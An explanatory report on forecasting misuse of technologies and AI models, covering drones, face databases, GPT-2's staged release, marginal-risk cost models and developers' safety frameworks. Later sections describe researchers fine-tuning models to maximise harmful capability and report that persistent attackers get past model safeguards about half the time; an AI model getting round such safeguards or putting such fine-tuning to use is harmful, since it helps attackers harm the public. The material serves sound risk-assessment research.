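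The players weren't looking very far ahead. According to Small Wars Journal, the Islamic State had used a shop-bought drone to watch its own fighters during the 2014 siege of Iraq's Baiji refinery, and it was planning drone bombings by 2015. The organisers had given drones to a team whose role was to be violent, so the game isn't evidence of how likely such attacks were, but it does show that people playing an armed group could think of them in the 20 minutes they had to plan each move. A drone manufacturer could have run the same exercise cheaply.

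### Early warnings about face databases

In early 1999 American newspapers reported that Image Data, a small company in New Hampshire, was buying driving-licence photographs from several states to build a national database for preventing cheque and identity fraud. *The Washington Post* then revealed that the US Secret Service had helped fund the project. After a public outcry, states backed out, and Congress required drivers' consent before a state could disclose their photographs for most purposes. But the law exempted government agencies, including the police.

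The protesters foresaw that someone would search licence photographs for purposes the drivers hadn't agreed to. Their protest led to restrictions on companies, but police forces later did much of the searching.

In 2001 Philip Agre, who taught information studies at the University of California, Los Angeles, published *Your Face Is Not a Bar Code*, an essay against automatic face recognition in public places. He expected face recognition to become far cheaper over the next two decades, along with cameras, image databases and computing. His timing was very good, as Clearview's database came to light in January 2020. But he was extrapolating from the price of electronics, which had been falling steadily for years. Harmful uses that depend on wars or changes of government are harder to foresee, because those events follow no such trend.

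A sceptic in 2001 could still have called the danger remote. That year, police in Tampa, Florida, used facial recognition to scan the crowd at the Super Bowl and then people in a nightlife district. The American Civil Liberties Union, which opposed the scanning, obtained the police logs and reported in January 2002 that the system had not correctly identified anyone in its database. The police abandoned it in 2003, having made no arrests with it. About two decades later, London's cameras can match faces in a crowd to a police database.

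### What OpenAI feared from GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue an opening sentence for a page or more. Getting a good result often took a few tries, and the model sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four malicious uses the company could imagine for its language model GPT-2: generating misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or money). OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, its training code and its data. It released only a version with 117 million parameters, about 8 percent of the full size.

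OpenAI called this decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could build a similar model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences.

At first OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each. It released a version with 345 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August. The full model followed on 5 November, according to Synced (2019). Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could use each size, how soon others might build an equivalent, and whether anyone was already misusing the smaller model. It also gave selected outside researchers early access to the larger versions.

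### What OpenAI found

Researchers at Cornell University showed people news articles written with GPT-2. In one group, 72 percent found them credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had picked the articles from the model's outputs, as a propagandist would, so the result measures a person working with GPT-2 rather than the model alone. In a later survey, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the 774-million-parameter version scored 6.72. OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason for releasing the full model.

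Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist propaganda. They showed that an extremist group could do the same, but not that any group had.

OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the full model's text. In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in everyday use would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate, because it would check so much honest writing. As in a large face search, even a small error rate would produce many false accusations.

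After nine months OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. The company may have raised a false alarm, the delay may have helped, or GPT-2 may not have been good enough to be worth misusing. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as such models became more reliable and coherent.

The delay probably made little difference by itself. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a language model more than five times as large. OpenAI also couldn't see how people used downloaded copies, so it might have missed some misuse. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that staged release provoked debate but that some still recommend it.

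### Machine-written text since 2019

Machine-written text became common only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample of 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. It estimates that about 24 percent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

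Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) gives a lower figure, 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026, and over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. Pew counted the pages that one detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues used that detector and a second one, then corrected for missed or wrongly flagged text. This difference in method may explain part of the gap.

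Neither figure measures harm. Visokay and colleagues found the most AI text, 27.5 percent of pages, on the sites least connected to the rest of the web, such as those of a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon. A hairdresser who asks a chatbot to improve her website is using it as a writing assistant, a use OpenAI had listed among the benefits in 2019.

Spam is closer to what OpenAI feared. TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* reports on a study of malicious emails up to April 2025, which found that AI wrote 51 percent of spam and 14 percent of targeted scams against businesses. Asaf Cidon, who worked on the study, was more alarmed by cheap voice cloning. The number of attacks has not increased dramatically. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted 425,808 phishing websites in June 2026, the highest monthly total since April 2023, when it counted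 597,789 (APWG, 2026). Because it counted websites rather than victims, these figures can't show whether the messages have become more convincing. But spammers seem to have used AI mainly to write messages they would have sent anyway.

The Iranian operators who placed nearly 100 articles under the names of invented journalists did almost exactly what OpenAI had described, but they began more than six years after its warning. OpenAI's list also had gaps, such as students handing in machine-written essays, which teachers were complaining about within weeks of ChatGPT's release. OpenAI predicted several kinds of misuse correctly, but it worried about them years too early, and the evidence so far suggests less harm than the amount of machine-written text might imply.

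### Hindsight bias

Anyone who reads about the drone war game today knows what the Islamic State did next, so the warning looks more obvious than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), first published in 1975, describes early experiments that measured it.

Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One passage described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The war could have ended in four ways: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence that gave the ending, but each group was given a different one, so three of them received false information. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the passage.

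Among English-speaking students, those who read only the passage put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 percent on average. Those who believed that the British had won put it at 57.2 percent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events and six versions of the experiment. The reported ending seemed more likely in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. He then asked 80 other students to answer as if they didn't know the ending. Their estimates for the reported ending were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who didn't know it.

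FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat this work and two failures. The successful study had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists consider medium-sized. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 Brazilians and found an effect of only 0.12. The two failures may be a single study, because both also examined depressive symptoms and report their main result in nearly the same words.

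Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that researchers have found hindsight bias in many experiments and real settings, so it is probably real, though its size varies. Fischhoff adds that warning people about it has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct what they knew at the time might reduce it. Dated documents help with this, because someone writing in June 2016 couldn't have known what would happen that October. But people who search for old warnings already know the outcome, and they tend to look for the ones that came true.

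### The technologies nobody turned into weapons

In April 2000 Japan's trade ministry put export controls on Sony's PlayStation 2 games console because its graphics hardware might help guide missiles. No army is known to have used one that way, but in 2010 the US Air Force built a supercomputer from about 1,700 PlayStation 3 consoles, partly to process radar images. A forecaster could therefore have been right that the military would use games consoles but wrong to expect them to guide missiles.

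A list of repurposed technologies usually leaves out failed warnings like this one, and also all the products that nobody worried about and nobody misused. That makes it easy to overrate a warning sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies launch 1,000 products, of which 400 are cheap to adapt. People turn 20 of the 1,000 into weapons, and 16 of those 20 were cheap to adapt:

16 ÷ 20 = 80% of the products that became weapons were cheap to adapt

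16 ÷ 400 = 4% of the products that were cheap to adapt became weapons

4 ÷ 600 = 0.7% of the other products became weapons

A historian who studies only the 20 weapons will notice that 80 percent of them were cheap to adapt. Cheap adaptation does matter in this example, since it makes a product six times as likely to become a weapon. But a regulator who treated all 400 cheaply adaptable products as future weapons would be wrong about 96 percent of them. Calculating the remaining 4 percent requires counting the products that stayed harmless, and no one seems to have done that for real technologies.

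Kalluri and colleagues' study of computer vision is a partial exception. They started with all the papers from one conference, not just those with a troubling history, but they counted patents rather than actual uses.

### Collingridge's dilemma

A correct warning can still come too late to be useful. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". He argued that by the time people can see the need, change has become slow and expensive. The makers of a new technology can still redesign it while it has few users, but there is little evidence of what it will do. Evidence builds up as more people use it, but factories, jobs and habits also come to depend on it.

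CNAS warned about the harmful use of consumer drones before the first killing with one, but after the best time to introduce controls. When it published its war game, it judged that limiting the spread of drones was "neither practical nor probable" because so many companies and countries were already making them.

Collingridge's dilemma is less severe if people can predict the kind of use early. The protesters of 1999 understood the risk to licence photographs before most states had made them searchable by face, and Congress could easily have included the police in its restrictions. But nobody could have shown the scale of the later searches, and without that evidence it is hard to persuade a legislature to give up a useful police power, or a company to give up sales.

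Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can correct easily, so that they can notice a mistake early and reverse it. He didn't think better forecasts would solve the problem. Staged release partly follows his advice, because a developer can stop before publishing the next version. But the developer can't take back weights it has already published, and it may lose control of the schedule. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted model and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

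### Signs that somebody will repurpose a technology

Most of the known cases ended badly, so nobody can reliably estimate how likely harm is when the signs they share appear. The evidence is still stronger for some signs than for others.

Existing demand is the best-supported predictor of harmful use. The Islamic State flew drones for reconnaissance before it dropped bombs from them, the Predator's manufacturer had thought about arming it years before the Air Force did, and spammers were sending billions of messages before they had language models. Demand is easy to identify in hindsight, so the most useful evidence is that people are already doing the same thing by a slower or more expensive method. Even then, the new tool has to be better than the old one. There were propagandists in 2019, but GPT-2 apparently wasn't useful enough to them to be worth the trouble.

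The evidence that ease of adaptation predicts who will repurpose a technology is good. Small groups armed quadcopters and prompted chatbots for harmful ends, while it took the US Air Force to put missiles on a Predator. The evidence that it predicts whether anyone will act is weaker. A few researchers easily fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda, yet OpenAI found no extremists doing so. The Predator also shows that difficulty won't stop a government that wants the result.

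There is moderately strong evidence that a buyer or user with legal authority makes reuse more likely, at least for surveillance. In June 2020 a Singaporean minister said the government would use data from TraceTogether, its covid contact-tracing system, only for contact tracing. The following January another minister told parliament that existing law let the police obtain the data for criminal investigations, and that they had already done so in a murder case. Legal authority matters less for weapons. The Islamic State repurposed technology without it, while the US Air Force had it but still put the Predator's lasers in storage after Kosovo.

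Data about identifiable people attracts new uses because an investigator can search it for anyone. Police searches of licence photographs and Israel's archive of phone calls support this explanation. So does a comparison with Germany, where the official covid app kept contact records on users' own phones, so the police had no central database of contacts to search. But no such reuse of the World Food Programme's records is known. The evidence is moderate for surveillance and doesn't cover devices such as drones.

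A sudden crisis affects when and how widely a technology is used more than what it is used for. Armed Predators reached Uzbekistan within three days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, but General Jumper had decided to arm them 16 months earlier. The Israeli army set up its targeting division in 2019 and greatly widened its list of permitted targets after 7 October 2023. These cases are good evidence that a crisis can speed up a use somebody has already prepared, but weak evidence that it creates new uses. They don't help a forecaster predict when the next crisis will come, but a developer can still ask what its customers would want to do with the product if a war began tomorrow.

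## How could a release decision count the cost of repurposing?

A developer that has identified a harmful use for its model still has to decide how heavily that use should count against releasing it. Any model can be misused, so the possibility of misuse can't be enough to rule out release, but the developer still needs to distinguish a model that helps attackers from one that doesn't. Estimating the expected harm from each use lets the developer weigh it against the model's benefits and see which facts the decision depends on.

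### A simple cost model

An expected cost is the size of a loss multiplied by the chance that it happens. If one house in 1,000 burns down each year and a house costs $300,000 to rebuild, an insurer expects to pay $300 a year for each house. A developer can make the same calculation for a harmful use of its model, with two adjustments. People could have done some of the harm with existing tools, and the developer's controls will stop some of the rest:

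expected cost = probability of the use × harm × share of the harm that existing tools would not have allowed × share that remaining controls fail to stop

"Remaining controls" are those that still work after release. For an open-weight model, these are mostly steps the developer took during training, such as leaving dangerous material out of the data.

For each form of release, the developer adds up the harm from all the misuses it can foresee and subtracts the total from the benefits. Keeping the model private is also an option, and in this simple version its benefits and harms are both zero.

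### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer foresees only one harmful use of a new model, a wave of fraud that would cost its victims $1 billion. It puts the probability at 0.2. Criminals could have done 70 percent of the damage with existing tools, so the added share is 0.3. Controls would stop 80 percent of the harm if the developer hosts the model, but only 10 percent if it releases the weights:

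Hosted: 0.2 × $1 billion × 0.3 × 0.2 = $12 million

Open-weight: 0.2 × $1 billion × 0.3 × 0.9 = $54 million

The benefits are $100 million for the hosted model and $130 million for the open-weight one, which more people can study and adapt. Hosting therefore has the higher net benefit, at $88 million compared with $76 million.

Now suppose that a rival has already released an equivalent open-weight model. Criminals could do most of the damage with that, so the added share falls to 0.1. The costs fall to $4 million and $18 million, and open release wins by $112 million to $96 million. Other changes can also reverse the result:

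| Change to the example | Hosted: benefit minus cost | Open-weight: benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $88 million | $76 million |
| Added share is 0.1 | $96 million | $112 million |
| Probability is 0.1 | $94 million | $103 million |
| Hosted controls stop only 50 percent | $70 million | $76 million |
| Harm is $3 billion | $64 million | −$32 million |

No developer knows these inputs precisely, so the point at which the decision changes is more useful than the totals. In the original example, the two options are equal when the added share is about 0.21. The developer then only has to judge whether the true share is higher or lower.

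The example also simplifies by using the same probability for both forms of release, although a criminal may prefer a model that nobody monitors. It also treats a dollar gained by the developer's customers as cancelling a dollar lost by a fraud victim, although the victim's loss may deserve more weight.

### What existing tools already allow

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) made the idea of counting only the added harm, or marginal risk, prominent in the debate over open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues ask how much a model increases the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow.

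Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The analyst then describes how much of this harm already happens, how society already defends against it, and what evidence there is that open models make it worse. The last two steps are to consider how easily people could defend against the new risk and to state the assumptions and uncertainties. The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Some showed that a model could produce dangerous information but did not examine whether the same information was already online.

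Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low when attackers use AI to search software for flaws, because attackers already had automated tools for this and defenders could use the same tools to find and repair the flaws first. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable when people make sexual images of someone without consent. Image-editing software had long made this possible, but an adapted open-weight model let people with no skill make such images of anyone they chose, and Kapoor and colleagues saw no easy defence.

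The later count of almost 35,000 downloadable models of real people suggests that the judgement about images still holds. The judgement about software flaws has held up less well. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that two closed models in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing. An assessment of marginal risk needs a date because both the models and the defences change.

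Kapoor and colleagues say their framework is not complete enough for deciding whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits. The cost model does weigh them, but it can't include a risk nobody has thought of, a limit Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge in their framework.

### Compared with what?

Marginal risk depends on the baseline, which is the situation a developer compares its release with. Suppose a new model makes a scam three times as likely to succeed as web search does, but no more likely than last month's models do. Its marginal risk is large if the baseline is web search and zero if the baseline is last month's models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, finds that the policies are inconsistent about whether the baseline includes existing AI models.

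*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a study by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, calls marginal risk a generally sensible approach. It finds that some companies' policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) identifies such a clause in Google DeepMind's framework, which lets the company justify deployment by comparing marginal risk with competitors.

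Counting only the harm that a release adds makes some sense. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, a company that withholds its own loses the benefits of release and protects few people. But two companies that both plan to release such a model could each cite the other's plans as a reason that its own release adds little harm. Neither would then count the harm that the two models made possible together.

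*Marginal Risk Is BS*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, objects that the concept of marginal risk "justifies unacceptable risk-taking". A calculation with invented numbers supports the objection. Suppose three companies each have an independent 50 percent chance of causing the same disaster. The chance that at least one does is 87.5 percent. If one company withdrew, the chance would still be 75 percent, so each company could truthfully say that it adds only 12.5 percentage points, and all three might go ahead on that reasoning.

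### Small increases add up

The same thing can happen over time. Suppose each new model raises the risk of some harm by 5 percent compared with the models already available, and every developer considers 5 percent acceptable. After ten releases:

1.05¹⁰ = 1.63

If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5 percent, the risk ends up 63 percent higher than at the start, although nobody approved an increase of more than 5 percent. The total is more than 50 percent because each increase applies to a risk that earlier releases have already raised.

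*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline for judging new ones could let risk grow exponentially. It considers this especially bad policy for open-weight models because, unlike hosted models, they can't be withdrawn if they turn out to be dangerous. Some developers accept this point. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, advises developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend in risk calls for a different limit.

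One remedy is to fix a ceiling on total risk in advance. If the ceiling were 30 percent above the starting level, five of these releases would stay below it, with a total increase of 28 percent, but a sixth would raise the total to 34 percent and exceed it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes how a company could apply such a limit. If the estimated risk is above the threshold, the company adds safety measures and estimates again. It might also have to notify a regulator that could veto the release. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes several levels of expected harm, with the company's responses to each specified beforehand. Deciding early helps because a company with a finished model and waiting customers has a strong motive to judge one more increase acceptable.

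A ceiling on total risk is harder to apply than a comparison with the previous model because, as GovAI's study notes, marginal risk is generally easier to measure than the total. If the ceiling covers every company's combined risk, somebody also has to divide the allowed risk among them. Otherwise the first five companies could use all of it and leave none for a sixth whose model is more useful. In aviation, the US regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, but AI companies mostly set their own limits.

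If other companies have already pushed the total risk above the ceiling, one developer's refusal to release a model may achieve little. It still makes sense for that developer to calculate how much risk its own release would add, while a regulator monitors the total. Better defences can lower the total, so a ceiling need not block new models forever.

### Hosting a model before releasing its weights

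A developer can host a model today and release the weights next year, but it can't take back weights it has released. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight risk. If a developer is unsure how dangerous its model is, it has a reason to start with hosting, which it can undo.

The fraud example shows how much this can be worth. Suppose the developer doesn't know whether the probability is 0.05 or 0.35 and considers both equally likely. The average is still 0.2, so hosting is still worth $88 million and open release $76 million. But the outcomes differ:

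If the probability is 0.05: hosted $97 million, open-weight $116.5 million

If the probability is 0.35: hosted $79 million, open-weight $35.5 million

If the developer hosts the model first and learns which probability is right, it can then choose the better option in each case:

($116.5 million + $79 million) ÷ 2 = $97.75 million

That is $9.75 million more than hosting the model permanently and $21.75 million more than releasing the weights immediately. The gain comes entirely from being able to change the decision. It would be smaller if the delay made users worse off or if the trial period's results were unclear.

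Waiting is not always worthwhile. If a rival's model has cut the added share to 0.1, open release is the better choice at either probability, so what the developer learned by waiting would not change its decision.

Z.AI followed this order with its GLM-5.3 model. According to Tse and colleagues, three of whom work for the company, vetted security partners tested the model first. Z.AI then gave more people hosted access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. OpenAI had less protection when it released GPT-2 in stages, because it published another set of weights at each stage and could not take them back.

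Tse and colleagues apply the principle by sorting models into three zones. A model in the green zone is safe enough for full release, even after someone has altered it. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. Tse and colleagues recommend lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a hosted model's provider can intervene later.

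A delay also helps people outside the company. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed systems can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that this gap was six months to a year.

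Hosting a model before releasing its weights can't reveal every way people might repurpose it. Users of the hosted version can't alter the weights, and they may behave well because they know someone is watching. A trial period probably lasts months, whereas a government may take years to find a new use for a product.

### A trial with 153 novices

A developer can start with past incidents to put numbers on this calculation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses them, along with expert opinion, to estimate how much harm would occur without language models, and then estimates how much the models add. The method works better for fraud, which is common, than for biological attacks, which are rare.

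Experiments can help to fill the gap. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners with potentially dangerous laboratory skills. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The participants worked for eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that resembled the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence.

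Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference small enough to be chance. People with AI got further on average through most of the work, and more of them learned to grow cells. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

So few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

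These ratios can be turned into the added share used in the cost model. If AI makes success 1.42 times as likely, then for every 142 successes with AI, 100 would have happened without it:

(142 − 100) ÷ 142 = 0.30

That happens to be the share in the fraud example. At the top of the range, 2.62, the added share is 0.62. At the bottom, AI makes success less likely, so the added share is zero. If the fraud example had this much uncertainty, open release would be better by $30 million at the bottom of the range, and hosting would be better by more than $50 million at the top, so the most careful public experiment of its kind would not settle the decision.

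The trial also tested less than an attack would require. Participants had a laboratory and supplies, which an attacker would have to obtain, and they performed the steps separately. On the other hand, the AI models dated from mid-2025, and 40 percent of the participants with access to AI never uploaded a picture for it to analyse. People with better models or more practice using them might do better, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

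Written tests of knowledge show a much larger effect. Zhang describes a March 2026 study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate on written biosecurity tasks as novices with only internet search. The same calculation would give an added share of 0.75. Both results can be right because a person may correctly answer a question about a laboratory procedure and still be unable to carry it out. A developer that used only written tests would probably overestimate the danger from novices.

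Specialists and experienced forecasters erred in the same direction. Before the trial, they predicted that 12 percent of people would succeed without AI and 27 percent with it, which implies an added share of 0.56. Developers often have nothing better than such forecasts, but they should treat them as rough.

### OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other models

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025, it made a different sort of estimate by comparing the model with others that people could already use. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers first trained a version to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. They did this because an attacker can alter an open-weight model, so testing only the official version would underestimate the danger.

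Overall, the altered model scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level. On biology tests, it was usually level with the best existing open-weight models or slightly ahead. In one set run by SecureBio, an outside organisation, it scored about three to five points higher than a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On the hardest hacking tests, which simulated whole computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

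Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a small risk, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They also called their results "noisy". Scores varied between tests, and the rival models didn't get the extra training that gpt-oss did. The unequal training strengthens the conclusion, because the rivals' worst cases were probably more dangerous than their scores, which would make the true gap between them and gpt-oss smaller than the measured one.

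The comparison can't give a figure for the cost model, because nobody knows how much harm three extra points on a biology test would cause. The points might represent facts that an attacker could easily find elsewhere, or the one step that had stopped him. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) criticizes such tests in general for measuring what a model can do rather than the risk it creates. OpenAI also had a stake in the result, although it published its methods and used some outside tests.

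In the assessment, OpenAI gave more weight to the harm a model would add than it had in earlier releases, because it would have little power to intervene after release. But Wallace and colleagues warned that developers must also consider the total harm, because a series of small advances could make open-weight models dangerous without any single large step.

### How much harm do controls stop?

The fraud example assumes that the controls on a hosted model stop 80 percent of the harm, which may be too optimistic. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by experts from many countries, found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, that chance is about 6.7 percent:

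1 − 0.933¹⁰ = 0.50

A company could therefore report that its safeguards block 93 percent of attempts, while half of persistent attackers still get through.

Safeguards could still stop more than half the harm. A provider may close an account after the third suspicious request, and someone who gets a forbidden answer may be unable to use it. Most would-be criminals are also less skilled than the testers. But in the fraud example, open release is the better choice if hosted controls stop less than 60 percent of the harm, so a company that defends hosting as safer should be able to show that its controls work.

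The figure also depends on who the user is. An anonymous fraudster has to avoid detection, while a government customer may have a contract, a private area of the cloud and staff with security clearances. For about three years, for example, Microsoft's controls did almost nothing about the Israeli army's archive of phone calls.

### Harms that are hard to price

Some critics would reject the calculation because it puts a price on things that have none. Rare catastrophes are also difficult to include because their probabilities are so uncertain. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion, and one expert puts its probability at 1 in 100,000 while another puts it at 1 in 1,000. Before any adjustment for existing tools or controls, the expected loss is $100 million on the first estimate and $10 billion on the second. No experiment can show which expert is right, and the difference would outweigh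 every other number in the decision.

A cost estimate can also leave out political harms. US immigration officers have run about 100,000 face scans. If an economist valued the time each scan took at $10, the total would be about $1 million. That figure would not include the harm to people who stopped going to protests because they feared being identified, or what a future government might do with the photographs.

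Ziosi and colleagues list discrimination and human rights violations among the harms that are difficult to estimate even roughly. They also warn that numbers can give a false sense of precision, especially when someone adds up very different harms. It isn't clear how much fraud a system would have to prevent to make up for one wrongful detention, or whether a single unacceptable risk should stop a release whatever its benefits.

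A developer that chooses its own inputs to this calculation can make almost any release look worthwhile. In the fraud example, lowering the probability from 0.2 to 0.1 is enough. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* argues that AI risk management is becoming a set of technical practices that suit large companies and the experts they employ, and that it does too little to reduce harm.

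These objections are good reasons not to rely on a single total, but a company that releases a model without writing down its benefits and harms has still, in effect, decided that the benefits outweigh the harms. Written estimates at least let an outsider see that the company assumed, say, a 10 percent chance of fraud, and ask why.

A developer can set limits on harms that nobody can sensibly price. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans, and accepted the loss of military contracts, without estimating the dollar cost of that surveillance. Setting a limit still requires some estimate of probability, because a ban on every model with any chance of contributing to a catastrophe would ban nearly all models. The developer could first exclude any form of release that breaks a limit, then compare the costs and benefits of the rest.

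### What developers' frameworks count

Many leading developers have published frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. Zhang found twelve such developers in April 2026. These frameworks usually work as if-then rules. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability, for example in helping someone make a biological weapon, the company must add specified protections or restrict access. Such rules can change a release decision. Zhang cites Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company did not release publicly because of its hacking ability.

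Unlike the cost model, most of the frameworks trigger action based on what a model can do. They don't multiply the potential harm by the probability that someone will cause it, or subtract the total from the benefits. This avoids some guesswork, since a company can test a model's abilities before release, but it makes the acceptable level of risk hard to see. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company below 25 percent on whether it defined its tolerance for risk in terms outsiders could check. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies often leave no safety margin for errors in their tests, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for one.

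Nearly all the frameworks have triggers for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some also cover harmful manipulation or AI that automates AI research. When OpenAI assessed gpt-oss, its framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. According to the 2025 review, companies mostly work from such fixed lists and have no process for finding risks outside them. Only Meta had committed to looking for new kinds of risk after release.

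These lists suit the misuse that developers fear from criminals and terrorists. Zhang found that the people described in the frameworks include novices with a basic technical education, small teams and professional hackers. The frameworks also mention states, but as possible attackers or makers of forbidden weapons. Zhang also notes that DeepSeek and other major open-weight developers have mostly not published such descriptions, although they have the least control over their models after release.

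These lists of dangers don't include government surveillance or the ordinary military use of a model. An intelligence unit that searches a population's phone calls needs good transcription and translation, and no company would treat those abilities as a danger threshold. Zhang quoted only passages about weapons and hacking, so some frameworks may mention surveillance elsewhere. Still, many of the best-documented cases of harmful repurposing, such as face searches on the street and software that helps an army find targets, don't fit the main categories.

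Companies have some reason to leave these uses out of their frameworks, which focus on catastrophes. Trying to cover every harm might weaken protection against the worst ones. Surveillance and military use can also be lawful, and companies address them in their usage terms. But those terms mostly take effect after the release decision and do little to restrain users of open-weight models.

A developer could include these uses in the calculation by naming the likely customer. In the case of the Israeli army unit's archive of phone calls, repurposing was likely once the unit had asked Microsoft for storage space. It was uncertain how much Microsoft's storage would add to the harm, and the controls were weak. Even these rough estimates would have given Microsoft a reason to ask questions before the army had stored millions of calls.

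People would still disagree about the size of the harm, because testing the model can't show whether faster targeting is a benefit or a danger. A company that sells to an army has to make a political and moral judgement about the war, and it could publish that judgement with its test results when it explains a release.

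## Who should answer for harm done with a repurposed system?

A developer can use a cost model to estimate the harm its release might cause, but it usually won't have to pay for that harm. The people who are defrauded, arrested or bombed bear the loss. The person who carries out the harm clearly bears responsibility, and often most of it. Whether the developer shares that responsibility is both a moral and a legal question, and the answers can differ because a court needs an identifiable victim, proof of what caused the injury and a rule it can apply to later cases.

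### The argument for shared responsibility

A developer shares moral responsibility with the person who did the harm if its release contributed to the harm, it could have foreseen that kind of harm, and it could have reduced the harm without unreasonable sacrifice.

In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo and Danks (2024) argue that developers of civilian AI are responsible for uses in conflicts that they could reasonably have foreseen, even if they never intended or thought about them. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head can't escape blame by refusing to consider where it will land. But suppose somebody has secretly built a machine that kills a stranger whenever you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. If you do so without knowing about the machine, you cause a death but are not to blame.

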